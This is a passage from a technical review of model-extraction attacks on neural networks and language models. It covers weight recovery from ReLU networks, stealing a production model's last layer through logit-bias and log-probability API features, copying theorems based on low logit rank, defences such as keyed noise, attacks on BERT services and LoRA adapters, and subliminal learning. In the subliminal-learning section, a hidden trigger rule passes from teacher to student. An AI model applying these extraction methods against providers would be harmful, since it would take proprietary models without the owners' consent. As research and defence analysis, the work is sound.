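An attacker who recovers only some of the weights could fill in the rest by training on the victim's labels. Biswas and colleagues tested this on networks with four hidden layers, trained on synthetic clusters of points or on CIFAR-10. They call the extraction assisted because their program reads the gaps between the victim's logits, as well as gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights, so the results don't show what an outsider could do. On one network trained on the synthetic data, the program recovered the weight directions of 142 of 256 units, but only 24 when it lost access to only the logit gaps.

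A copy can match a network's predictions without recovering all its weights. For a synthetic ReLU network with 256 hidden units, the program recovered the weight directions of only 139 units, yet the copy agreed with the victim on every evaluation input. The task was so easy that plain distillation did equally well. The largest victims were two CIFAR-10 networks with 832 hidden units, which classified only about half the test images correctly.

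One of these used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The program recovered the directions of 807 of the victim's units, but the copy agreed with the victim on only 58.3% of images, compared with 52.9% for distillation alone with the same labels. This may be partly because only about 54% of the recovered directions had the right sign, hardly better than guessing.

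The final stage used between 57,000 and 211,000 label requests for each of the six synthetic networks, not counting requests made during the earlier extraction. Running the pipeline on all six took about 14 minutes.

### How far this is from a deployed model

A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 700,000 times as large as the biggest network in the table. It is nearly 60,000 times as large as even the network with 1.2 million parameters, for which the researchers assumed they already had most of the information. Language models also contain components that these attacks don't handle. The attack on GLU blocks, a type of layer found in many language models, treats a block in isolation, but a customer can query only the whole model. A separate line of work recovers the last layer of a language model through its interface.

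Numerical precision is another obstacle, because most of these attacks compare answers that differ only slightly. Near 5, 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.004 apart, compared with about 10⁻¹⁵ for 64-bit numbers. Rounding to 16 bits would erase the differences in the two-weight example unless the attacker took much larger steps, which might cross other kinks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the existing attacks don't apply to its larger 16-bit convolutional networks. Even with 64-bit numbers, Liu and colleagues name rounding errors as the main limit on their complete attack, because errors from each layer carry over into the next.

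The attacks also send inputs that no customer would. Liu and colleagues let each input value range from −1,000 to 1,000, far beyond ordinary pixel values. An owner who rejects such inputs would make the attack harder, but the attacker would then need to copy the network only on the smaller range of inputs the owner accepts.

These obstacles are practical, and no theorem shows that they must stop every efficient attack. Researchers got past the limit of about three hidden layers, which had held since 2020, once they found out why the method was failing.

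### Training a network to resist extraction

*Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) proposes a defence against the kink attacks. These attacks sort kinks by unit, which requires different units to have clearly different weights. The defence adds a term to the training loss that pulls the weights of units in the same layer towards each other. Kurian and Aysu report that this changes accuracy by less than 1% and adds no overhead when the model runs. The attack extracted unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours but failed on protected ones even in long runs.

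The defence doesn't rest on a hardness proof. Kurian and Aysu estimate how likely the existing attack is to succeed, which doesn't limit what a different attack could do. Making the weights completely identical wouldn't help, because two units with the same weights and bias act as one:

$$2\max(0, w\cdot x - 1) + 3\max(0, w\cdot x - 1) = 5\max(0, w\cdot x - 1).$$

The attacker would recover the single unit on the right. If two units have the same weights but different biases, their kinks are parallel and some distance apart, so an attack that also compared biases might separate them. The protection seems to come from units that are too similar for the current method to sort but not similar enough to merge.

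The query algorithm for networks with one hidden layer works for every choice of weights, so no training penalty can make these networks computationally hard to extract.

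## Low-rank structure in language models

The kink attacks change an input by tiny amounts, which an attacker cannot do when the input is text. Large language models have a different weakness, because the scores they return vary in far fewer independent ways than there are scores. An attacker can measure this low-rank structure through the interface, and in one idealised case the structure is enough to copy the whole model.

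### The last layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each prompt it computes a hidden state, a list of h numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one logit for every token in its vocabulary. The model's width, h, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. The early LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

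Consider a model with a vocabulary of 4 and a width of 2:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden state (a, b) gives the logits (a, b, a + b, a − b). Although the model returns four numbers, all its possible outputs lie in a plane. Suppose one prompt gives (2, 1, 3, 1) and another gives (1, 3, 4, −2). Any further output is a weighted sum of these two, such as (3, 4, 7, −1), which is their sum. An attacker who has both outputs can work out the last two logits for a new prompt from the first two.

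In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) estimated the width of real models by sending them random prompts and counting how many of the resulting logit vectors were linearly independent. Rounding errors make this count unreliable, so they looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how far the vectors spread in each independent direction. On five of six open models, the estimate was within one of the true width. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

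The same calculation recovers W itself, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. No query can remove all of this ambiguity. In the example, doubling the first number in every hidden state and halving the first column of W leaves every output unchanged.

Owners often store weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, and in principle only one of the infinitely many candidate matrices would contain only properly rounded values. Finding that matrix is NP-hard in general, but Carlini and colleagues point out that some instances may still be easy.

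### What attackers recovered from production models

Commercial interfaces didn't return full logit vectors. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens. An attacker could combine these two features to recover the missing logits. Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 5 and another token has a logit of −3. If the attacker adds a bias of 10 to the second token, it moves into the top five with a log-probability 2 above the first token's. Subtracting the bias shows that its original logit was 8 below the first token's. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives every logit relative to the top one, which is sufficient for the attack.

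With OpenAI's permission, the researchers attacked five models that were available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish two of them.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
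| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They also noted that customers could use the weakness to check which model a provider is serving, because a model's outputs lie in a subspace that identifies it.

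The last layer is a small part of a language model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, W has 32,000 × 4,096 (about 131 million) entries, roughly 2% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer below.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that many of the weights below the last layer can't be identified from outputs. In a toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output, because the signals entering that layer used only 8 of 64 dimensions. This protects the weights but not the model's behaviour, since an attacker who wants a working copy doesn't need weights that never affect an output.

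### Changing the interface

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack. Possible defences included removing the logit bias, or refusing to combine it with log-probabilities in one query. The second option makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can still raise another token's bias until the model chooses that token instead, and the bias needed equals the gap between the two logits. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that finding the output subspace of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $16,000 with a basic version of this search, compared with about $500 using log-probabilities.

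Interfaces still offer some of these features. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that still offered a logit bias and the log-probability of the top token, which allows such a search. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models return scores for the top 20 tokens. Without a logit bias, most of the vector's entries remain unknown, and the missing entries differ between prompts.

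A provider could also return noisy logits. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, tried to hide the width of Mistral-7B, an open model, and found that several simple kinds of noise fail:

- Adding the same offset to every output barely changes the number of independent directions.
- If the noise is fresh for each query, the attacker can repeat each prompt about 40 times and average the answers.
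- Multiplying each logit by a random factor between 1 and 11 ruins the model's text but still reveals the width.
- Sorting the noise into the same order as the logits preserves the ranking of the tokens, but the sorted noise alone reveals the width, so even a bare ranking carries a trace of the last layer.

In the version that survived their attacks, the owner applies a pseudorandom function with a secret key to the model's last hidden state and uses the result to generate the noise. Repeating a prompt gives the same noise, so an attacker can't average it out, and different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Before adding the noise, the owner also passes the scaled logits through a nonlinear function that mostly changes the low ones.

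The protected model scored 56.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 57.8% for the original. But the curved function greatly changed the probabilities. Their KL divergence from the originals, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, was about 3.3. Adding noise without the curved function kept the divergence to 0.12 in one setting, but the test score fell to 55.3%. A customer who needs accurate probabilities would therefore have to accept either distorted probabilities or a larger drop in test score.

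The PRF's security guarantees only that an attacker can't predict the noise without the key. The evidence that the width stays hidden is that Boyle and colleagues' attacks didn't find it. Even if this defence worked perfectly, it would hide the model's width but not the text that the model produces.

### From the next token to whole continuations

The width of the last layer limits only how the scores for the next token can vary. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* introduced a way to look for similar structure in longer continuations.

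Choose a set of prompts, called histories, and a set of continuations, called futures. The logit matrix has one row for each history h and one column for each pair of a future f and a next token z. If Σ is the vocabulary, the entry is

$$L(h,(f,z)) = \log \Pr[z \mid hf] - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z'\in\Sigma}\log \Pr[z' \mid hf].$$

The matrix entry for the history "The capital of France", the future "is" and the token "Paris" is the logit of "Paris" after "The capital of France is", minus the average logit over the vocabulary. A model has logit rank d if the matrix has rank at most d for every choice of histories and futures.

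Each row contains everything needed to continue its prompt. If the rank is d, every other row is a weighted sum of d well-chosen rows, so the model's behaviour after any prompt follows from its behaviour after those d prompts.

A narrow last layer doesn't guarantee low rank across many futures. With a last layer of width 2, the columns for any single future have rank at most 2. But the weighted sum that works for one future may fail for another, so the columns for two futures together could have rank 4, and adding more futures could raise the rank further.

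Real models have approximately low logit rank. Researchers measured this in several open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The i-th singular value of the resulting logit matrix fell roughly as i^−α, with α = 0.536 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

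When α is above 1/2, any given relative error can be achieved with a fixed rank, however large the matrix grows, but when α is below 1/2, the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the matrix's size. An untrained OLMo model had α = 0.374, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

However, the trained model is only just above the threshold. With α = 0.536, the bound on the relative error falls as the rank to the power −0.036. Halving the bound therefore requires multiplying the rank by more than 200 million, so a fixed rank can still be enormous.

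The researchers also used the low-rank structure to generate text. They wrote a target prompt as a weighted sum of nonsense prompts, made by shuffling tokens between texts. They then generated a continuation by querying the model only on the nonsense prompts and combining the logits with the same weights. The continuation reflected information from the target prompt, and the method's next-token probabilities were closer to the model's than an earlier training checkpoint's were. Finding the weights still required queries that included the target prompt.

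Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, measured the average error of low-rank approximations directly. They took 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures, each 1 to 20 tokens long, from OLMo2-1b and tried ranks from 5 to 500. The error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. It was almost the same for matrices with half or a quarter as many entries, which suggests the pattern would continue in larger ones.

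### Hard from samples, easy from queries

Low logit rank doesn't make a model easy to learn from ordinary text samples. Suppose a model writes 100 random bits and then one more bit, which is the parity of the bits in a secret set S of positions with probability 0.9 and the opposite otherwise. Learning S from samples is the noisy parity problem, which computer scientists widely believe to be intractable.

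This model's logit matrix has rank 1. When the text is split in the middle, the first half affects the logits for the second half only through whether it has an even or odd number of ones in S. The centred logits are zero until the last bit, where they are 1.1 or −1.1. Every row of the matrix is therefore the same pattern or that pattern with the signs reversed.

Gaussian elimination, which solves the noise-free problem, fails here because it adds equations and their errors accumulate. If each equation is right 90% of the time, a sum of 20 is right only 50.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

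An attacker who can query logits avoids the noise, because the interface returns the probability itself. The earlier attack on parities, which submits one string per position with a 1 only at that position, therefore works here too.

Golowich and colleagues prove that this advantage extends far beyond parities. An algorithm with logit queries can copy any model of approximately low logit rank in polynomial time, provided that the approximation is good enough. If the texts have T tokens and the rank is d, the number of queries is at most about

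$$\frac{T^{13}\, d^4\, |\Sigma|^4}{\varepsilon^4},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the total variation distance, which means that the copy and the victim assign probabilities within ε of each other to every possible set of texts.

Low logit rank has an exact definition, ordinary training seems to produce something close to it, and an efficient algorithm can copy every model that has it. None of the properties measured in trained ReLU networks meets all three conditions. The theorem also implies that some models must have high logit rank, such as a model whose last token usually matches the output of a pseudorandom function (PRF). If that model had low logit rank, the algorithm could learn the PRF, which no efficient algorithm can do.

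Earlier theory covered models in which the matrix of probabilities, rather than logits, has low rank. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies these models, which include hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model. Modern models don't have this structure, because a long continuation that is likely after one prompt is almost impossible after another. Each prompt's row of probabilities barely overlaps with the others, so it can't be a weighted sum of them.

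### How the copying algorithm works

For each position in the text, the algorithm stores a basis, which is a list of prompts with known logits. It writes each new prompt as a weighted sum of basis prompts and predicts the next token from the same weighted sum of their logits. Suppose a new prompt equals twice prompt A minus prompt B, and the next-token logits are (1, 0, −1) after A and (0, 1, −1) after B. The predicted logits are (2, −1, −1). The algorithm samples a token, adds it to the text, and writes the longer prompt in terms of the basis for the next position.

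The rows are too long to compare in full, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible futures of 20 tokens. The algorithm instead finds its weights using a short list of test futures, then checks the weights on futures sampled from the victim. If the weights fail on one of these, the algorithm adds that future to the list and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction the list had missed, so in a space of d dimensions the weights can fail only about d times per position, up to logarithmic factors.

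The algorithm must also keep small errors in the logits from growing. If it converted the weights from one basis to the next, the weights could grow by a factor of about d at each token, and the errors would grow with them. For d = 500, that would be a factor of 10⁵⁴ after 20 tokens. The algorithm instead solves for the weights at all positions together, using a linear program that allows no weight above a small limit. It picks basis prompts for which such small weights exist.

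The copy is a table of logits with a procedure for combining them, not a neural network. It is also not functionally equivalent to the victim, because the theorem measures average error on texts that the victim is likely to write. If the victim behaved like a PRF only after one very rare phrase, the copy could miss that behaviour without noticeably raising the average error.

Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the method on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. With rank 4,000, the copy produced readable sentences, though in one story a baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper". This result is encouraging for a copy that contains no neural network, but it is far from reproducing a commercial model.

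### The gap between the theorem and the measurements

The theorem needs a much better low-rank approximation than real models seem to allow. If the average error of the approximation is ε_avg, the guarantee means something only when

$$T^{31}\, d^{9.5}\, |\Sigma|^4\, \varepsilon_{\text{avg}} < 1,$$

again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The error therefore has to fall faster than d^−9.5 as the rank grows, whereas in OLMo2-1b it fell as d^−0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the rank. An attacker starting from rank 500 would need a rank of about 512,000.

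Raising the rank makes the guarantee's condition harder for the attacker to meet. If the error falls as d^−0.1, the left-hand side grows as d^9.4. For 20-token texts and a vocabulary of 100,000, the other factors come to about 2 × 10⁶⁰, so the error would have to be below 10⁻⁶⁰ even at rank 1.

The query bound is just as far from practice. With the same text length and vocabulary, rank 500 and ε = 0.1, it is about 5 × 10⁵¹ queries. This is only an upper bound, and the TinyStories experiment suggests that the method can do something useful well outside the range the theorem covers. Golowich and colleagues don't know whether the required error must depend on the rank, but they say it must depend to some extent on text length and vocabulary.

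The theorem shows that an owner whose interface returns logits can't rely on the hardness of noisy parity to prevent copying, even though a language model can encode that problem. It doesn't prove that anyone can efficiently copy OLMo2-1b or a larger commercial model.

### Interfaces that hide the logits

Many interfaces return only text. An attacker can still estimate logits by sending the same prompt many times and counting the tokens that come back, but rare tokens make this expensive. If the centred logits range from −λ to λ, the number of samples needed for one prompt is on the order of

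$$\frac{e^{2\lambda}\,|\Sigma|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where ε is now the error allowed in each logit. For λ = 10, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an error of 0.1, that is about 5 × 10¹⁵ samples.

Raising the temperature can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Temperature divides all the logits by a number that the customer chooses, so a high temperature makes rare tokens more common. If the interface allows a temperature high enough to bring λ down to 1, the estimate falls to about 70 million samples per prompt. The attacker then multiplies the estimated logits by the temperature to recover the originals. This also multiplies the errors, so the logit estimates have to be correspondingly more precise. Golowich and colleagues note that the total number of samples still grows only polynomially.

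It is an open question whether an algorithm can copy every model of low logit rank in polynomial time from samples alone, at ordinary temperature. Noise does not protect the noisy parity model, because an attacker who chooses the prompts can repeat each one a few dozen times and take the majority answer. But an algorithm that worked for all models of low logit rank with exponentially small error would solve what appears to be an open problem about learning Boolean functions from queries.

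Hiding the logits therefore blocks the cheapest attacks on the last layer and makes the copying theorem much harder to apply, but it doesn't prove that copying is hard. An attacker can still distill the model from its text output, without logits.

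## Public relatives and public data as a head start

Someone who distills a model seldom has a reason to train a network from random weights. Many deployed models are fine-tuned versions of a model that anyone can download, so their owners are keeping secret only the changes made by fine-tuning.

The hardness proofs don't account for an attacker who holds the public weights W₀ from which the victim was fine-tuned. A network that computes a pseudorandom function is hard to copy because its key looks uniformly random to the attacker before the first query. The victim's weights don't look random to an attacker who has W₀, because they probably lie close to it. A theorem that protected the victim from this attacker would have to cover the weights that fine-tuning produces from that particular W₀, and none of the theorems discussed so far does.

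### Counting the unknown weights

The attacker's task is now to find the difference between the victim's weights and the public ones. How large that difference is depends on how the owner fine-tuned the model. A common cheap method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each public matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula as

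$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the update. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. With r = 8, the two thin matrices together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. (If the owner fine-tunes every weight, all 16.8 million entries may change, though usually not by much.)

Public weights can reduce the number of unknowns without reducing the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose an attacker could query this matrix on its own, sending a vector x and receiving Wx. Without the public weights W₀, 4,096 queries are enough, since each can reveal one column. With them, the attacker can subtract W₀x to see the effect of the update alone. The simplest update has rank 1 and turns x into b(a·x) for secret vectors a and b. One answer gives the direction of b, but each answer gives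 only one number about a, so finding all of a still takes 4,096 queries.

Recovering only a low-rank update saves queries when each answer contains less than the full vector Wx. If the interface returned one entry of Wx per query, chosen by the attacker, recovering the whole matrix would take 16.8 million queries. A rank-8 update would take about 65,000, because eight of its rows and eight of its columns normally determine the rest.

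### A secret last layer

The difference from the public model is easiest to find when the owner freezes the public network and trains only a new last layer. The attacker can then run the public network locally and compute the hidden state h for any input. The logits are Wh + b, so each answer gives one linear equation per class. If h has 768 entries, there are 769 unknowns per class, and 769 suitable queries determine them all.

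The last-layer attack on production language models recovered W only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix, because the hidden states were secret. Here the attacker knows the hidden states, so the ambiguity disappears.

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021) describes attacks of this kind on language classifiers. When the classifier used a frozen public encoder, algebra was enough to extract a high-fidelity copy from a small number of realistic queries, which the owner could not have distinguished from a customer's. When the owner had also fine-tuned the encoder, algebra alone was not enough, but combining it with training gave a better copy than training alone, without extra queries.

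### Services built on BERT

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, attacked classifiers and question-answering systems in which fine-tuning had changed every weight. Each victim and each copy started from BERT-large, a public language model. The attackers had none of the victims' training data. They sent the victims either random strings of words or text from Wikipedia. For tasks that need a pair of inputs, they used simple rules, such as making up a "question" from words in the passage. They then fine-tuned their own BERT on the victims' answers.

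| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 |

When the victim models returned only labels instead of probabilities, the copies' accuracy on the two classification tasks fell by less than one percentage point. But the copies were not functionally equivalent to the victims. On fresh Wikipedia queries, the question-answering copy's answers scored only 59.2 out of 100 against its victim's on F1, a measure of word overlap.

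Krishna and colleagues also trained a smaller question-answering network whose only pretrained part was a public list of word vectors. It could learn the task, reaching 79.5 F1 when trained on real questions labelled by the victim, but it reached only 58.9 when trained on Wikipedia queries. The BERT copy reached 72.4 with a tenth as many queries. In this comparison, pretraining therefore cut the number of queries the attacker needed by more than 90%, although the two networks also differed in size and design.

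Having the same base as the victim mattered less, and Krishna and colleagues concluded that matching architectures is "a secondary concern". Attackers who started from XLNet-large, a different public model that is better at this task, reached 89.2 F1 against the BERT victim. Attackers with the matching base needed between five and ten times as many queries to match that score. Matching helped somewhat when the attacker's model was held fixed. On the sentence-implication task, copies based on the smaller BERT-base scored 75.7% against a BERT-base victim and 72.5% against a BERT-large one.

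The strongest public model, not the closest relative, gave the best head start to an attacker who wanted task accuracy. The difference-from-base argument can't explain the XLNet result, because XLNet's weights don't differ from BERT's in a way the attacker could use. Both bases supplied general knowledge of language, which the attacker would otherwise have had to extract from the victim or learn from data.

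### Stealing an adapter

Matching seems to matter more in attacks on LoRA adapters for image classifiers. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a public vision model with rank-4 adapters on five datasets. Their attacker knows the class names and uses a language model to write varied descriptions of each class and an image generator to draw them. The attacker first trains a copy on these pictures, labelled with their intended classes, then queries the fine-tuned model only on pictures where the copy disagrees with the intended class or is unsure.

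Wang and colleagues gave every attack 10,000 queries and ran it twice, starting once from the victim's own base model and once from another public model of the same architecture. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting copies alongside that of copies made by Knockoff Nets, an older attack that uses photographs from the web.

| Dataset | Victim | StolenLoRA, same base | StolenLoRA, other base | Knockoff Nets, same base | Knockoff Nets, other base |
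|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.1% | 73.2% | 50.1% | 71.0% | 6.8% |
| Objects | 94.5% | 89.3% | 65.0% | 85.7% | 41.3% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 82.6% | 65.1% | 79.2% | 41.8% |
| Food | 91.1% | 80.6% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 14.5% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 87.5% | 61.2% | 76.2% | 14.2% |

The 96.6% success rate in the abstract is the ratio of the copy's accuracy to the victim's on indoor scenes when the copy and the victim started from the same base. The best ratio with the other base was 76.1%.

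These gaps are large, but they overstate the value of matching the victim's base. That base was trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large image collection, while the second was trained without labels on the smaller ImageNet-1k. The second base may have been a worse starting point for these tasks regardless of the victim. Separating the two explanations would require a victim built on the second base as well, as in the BERT experiments.

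A matching base model also did not help an attacker with unsuitable queries. One of the older attacks in the comparison trains a generator against the victim to create its query images, and the resulting copies stayed below 3% accuracy on all five datasets. Such methods can need millions of queries.

Wang and colleagues tried a defence in which the owner trains two accurate adapters that give different probabilities and picks one at random for each query. On the bird dataset, this cut the Knockoff Nets copy built on the matching base from about 71% to 21%. The more selective version of StolenLoRA lost only about 10 points.

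Neither the BERT study nor the adapter study directly measures how many queries a matching base saves over an equally good base that doesn't match, and no other published work seems to have measured it.

### A few answers and many images

Public data can replace queries even without a public relative. In a semi-supervised attack, the attacker collects many unlabelled inputs, gets the victim model's labels for a few, and uses the rest to learn what the inputs look like. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, in which the copy predicts labels for the unlabelled images and then trains on those predictions. Training also uses altered versions of the images to keep the copy from reinforcing its own mistakes.

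On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, a copy trained on unlabelled images and the victim's answers to 250 queries reached 95.8% accuracy, against 97.4% for the victim. Without the unlabelled images, 250 answers gave 79.3% and 4,000 gave 94.3%. On CIFAR-10, 250 queries gave 88.0% with the unlabelled images and 53.4% without them, against 95.8% for the victim. On both datasets, matching the 250-query copy without unlabelled images would take at least sixteen times as many queries.

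The attacker had the same images the owner used to train the victim model, without the labels. This assumption is generous to the attacker when the owner is a company with private data, but less so for a task like reading digits, where similar images are easy to find.

It is also debatable how much of the victim such an attack extracts. The SVHN copy agreed with the victim on 96.4% of test images, only slightly more often than the copy predicted the correct label. An attacker with 250 correct labels from any other source could probably have trained a similar model.

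A larger experiment by Jagielski and colleagues points the same way. The victim was trained on a billion Instagram photographs, and the attacker had the public ImageNet collection. When the victim labelled a tenth of the collection, about 130,000 images, a copy trained on those labels had the right answer among its top five guesses 84.8% of the time, compared with 83.5% using ImageNet's own labels for the same images. Also training the copy to tell which way up the unlabelled images were raised the 84.8% to 86.2%. When the victim labelled all 1.3 million images, the copy reached 94.3%, which was 0.6 points higher than with ImageNet's labels. The victim itself scored 97.2%.

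In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied many attacks and found that access to data resembling the victim's affected success more than the attacker's method of choosing queries. They also found that attackers often still bear the cost of collecting data, which papers on extraction commonly assume they avoid. Suitable data is thus the attacker's best head start, and for some tasks the difficulty of getting it is the owner's main protection.

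### Subliminal learning

A shared base can also let one model pick up another's traits from unrelated data, even without well-chosen queries. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model with the same base, fine-tuned on those lists, came to prefer owls too. The researchers called this subliminal learning and proved a theorem that partly explains it.

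Call the model that produces the data the teacher and the model that trains on it the student. Both start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some task and ends at θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction in which the task loss falls fastest. For any input x, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights at θ₀. The teacher's outputs on x now differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

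$$\eta\varepsilon\, J^{\top}J\Delta.$$

To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, take the dot product with Δ:

$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta\varepsilon\, J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, whatever x is. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even if x is unrelated to the teacher's task.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the teacher has moved by (0.1, 0) from the student's weights. On an unrelated input, the output rises by 0.6 per unit of the first weight and 0.8 per unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.06 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, the student moves by 0.5 × 0.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.018, 0.024), and its distance from the teacher falls from 0.1 to about 0.085.

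*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that this argument requires both models to start from the same weights, so that J is the same matrix for both. If the student started from different weights and its output fell by 0.6 per unit increase in the first weight, the same signal would push that weight in the wrong direction.

The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a whole training run in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their teacher was a small network with ten outputs for the MNIST digits and three spare outputs that its training ignored. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only the three spare outputs, on images of pure noise. It classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

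The student's updates were typically almost perpendicular to those that would teach it the digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but on 78% of steps they had a small component in the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

### Transfer between different bases

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base. Later work has found exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small language models on number lists and compared each student with control students whose teacher had no special preference. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly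 than any control did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in random starting weights and training data order, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

Most of the effect disappeared even when the models were closely related. Pythia models that started from the same random weights but saw the pretraining data in a different order had a median gain of 6.0 points.

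A shared base no longer gave a consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of number lists, and preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. One reason is that these probabilities cover animal names even when the text mentions no animals. Leaving the names out of the training signal sharply reduced the transfer.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and that it usually weakened or disappeared if the system prompt changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues, however, observed it with full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

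### What subliminal learning means for extraction

A customer who starts from the same base model as the owner can acquire part of the owner's model's special abilities from its answers to unrelated prompts. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a large language model to predict the outputs of a randomly generated network with 420 parameters. They then trained a student from the same base on the teacher's answers to 260,000 unrelated prompts, after removing digits and words related to the task. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the small network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. Before this training, the same model could hardly produce an answer in the right format.

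A hidden rule also passed partly from teacher to student. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts, and never when the name was a man's. A copy of a fine-tuned model may therefore pick up behaviour on inputs that the attacker never tried.

This is a very inefficient method of extraction, though. The student of the small network needed the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained on the text alone learned the answer format but explained none of the variation. An attacker who knew about the task could ask for the answers directly.

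The theorem doesn't guarantee an efficient attack either. It establishes which direction the student moves, but not how far. In the example with two weights, if the student trains on that one input until its output matches the teacher's, it stops at (0.036, 0.048), still 0.08 away from the teacher. Other inputs could bring it closer, but the theorem puts no limit on how many queries that would take.

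The movement can also be exactly zero. Suppose an owner takes the ten-feature box network described earlier, publishes it, and then moves the secret box slightly. On nearly every input both versions output zero, and so does every slightly altered version, so J is zero and the student doesn't move at all. The theorem holds for this network, and an attacker who relied on random queries would learn nothing. (An attacker who knew the old position of the box could search near it, which is a real head start but a different one.)

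Starting from the same *random* weights as the victim helps an attacker little when the attacker can use ordinary inputs. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiment on clothing images, copies agreed with the victim on about 93% of test images whether or not they shared its starting weights.

### When a relative is missing or no help

If a company trains its model from scratch and never publishes an early version, the attacker has no W₀ to subtract. This may be true of many closed frontier models. A distilled version, if one is public, behaves like the victim but need not have similar weights, or even the same architecture. The attacker can use it as a good starting copy, but it doesn't reduce the search to a small difference in weights.

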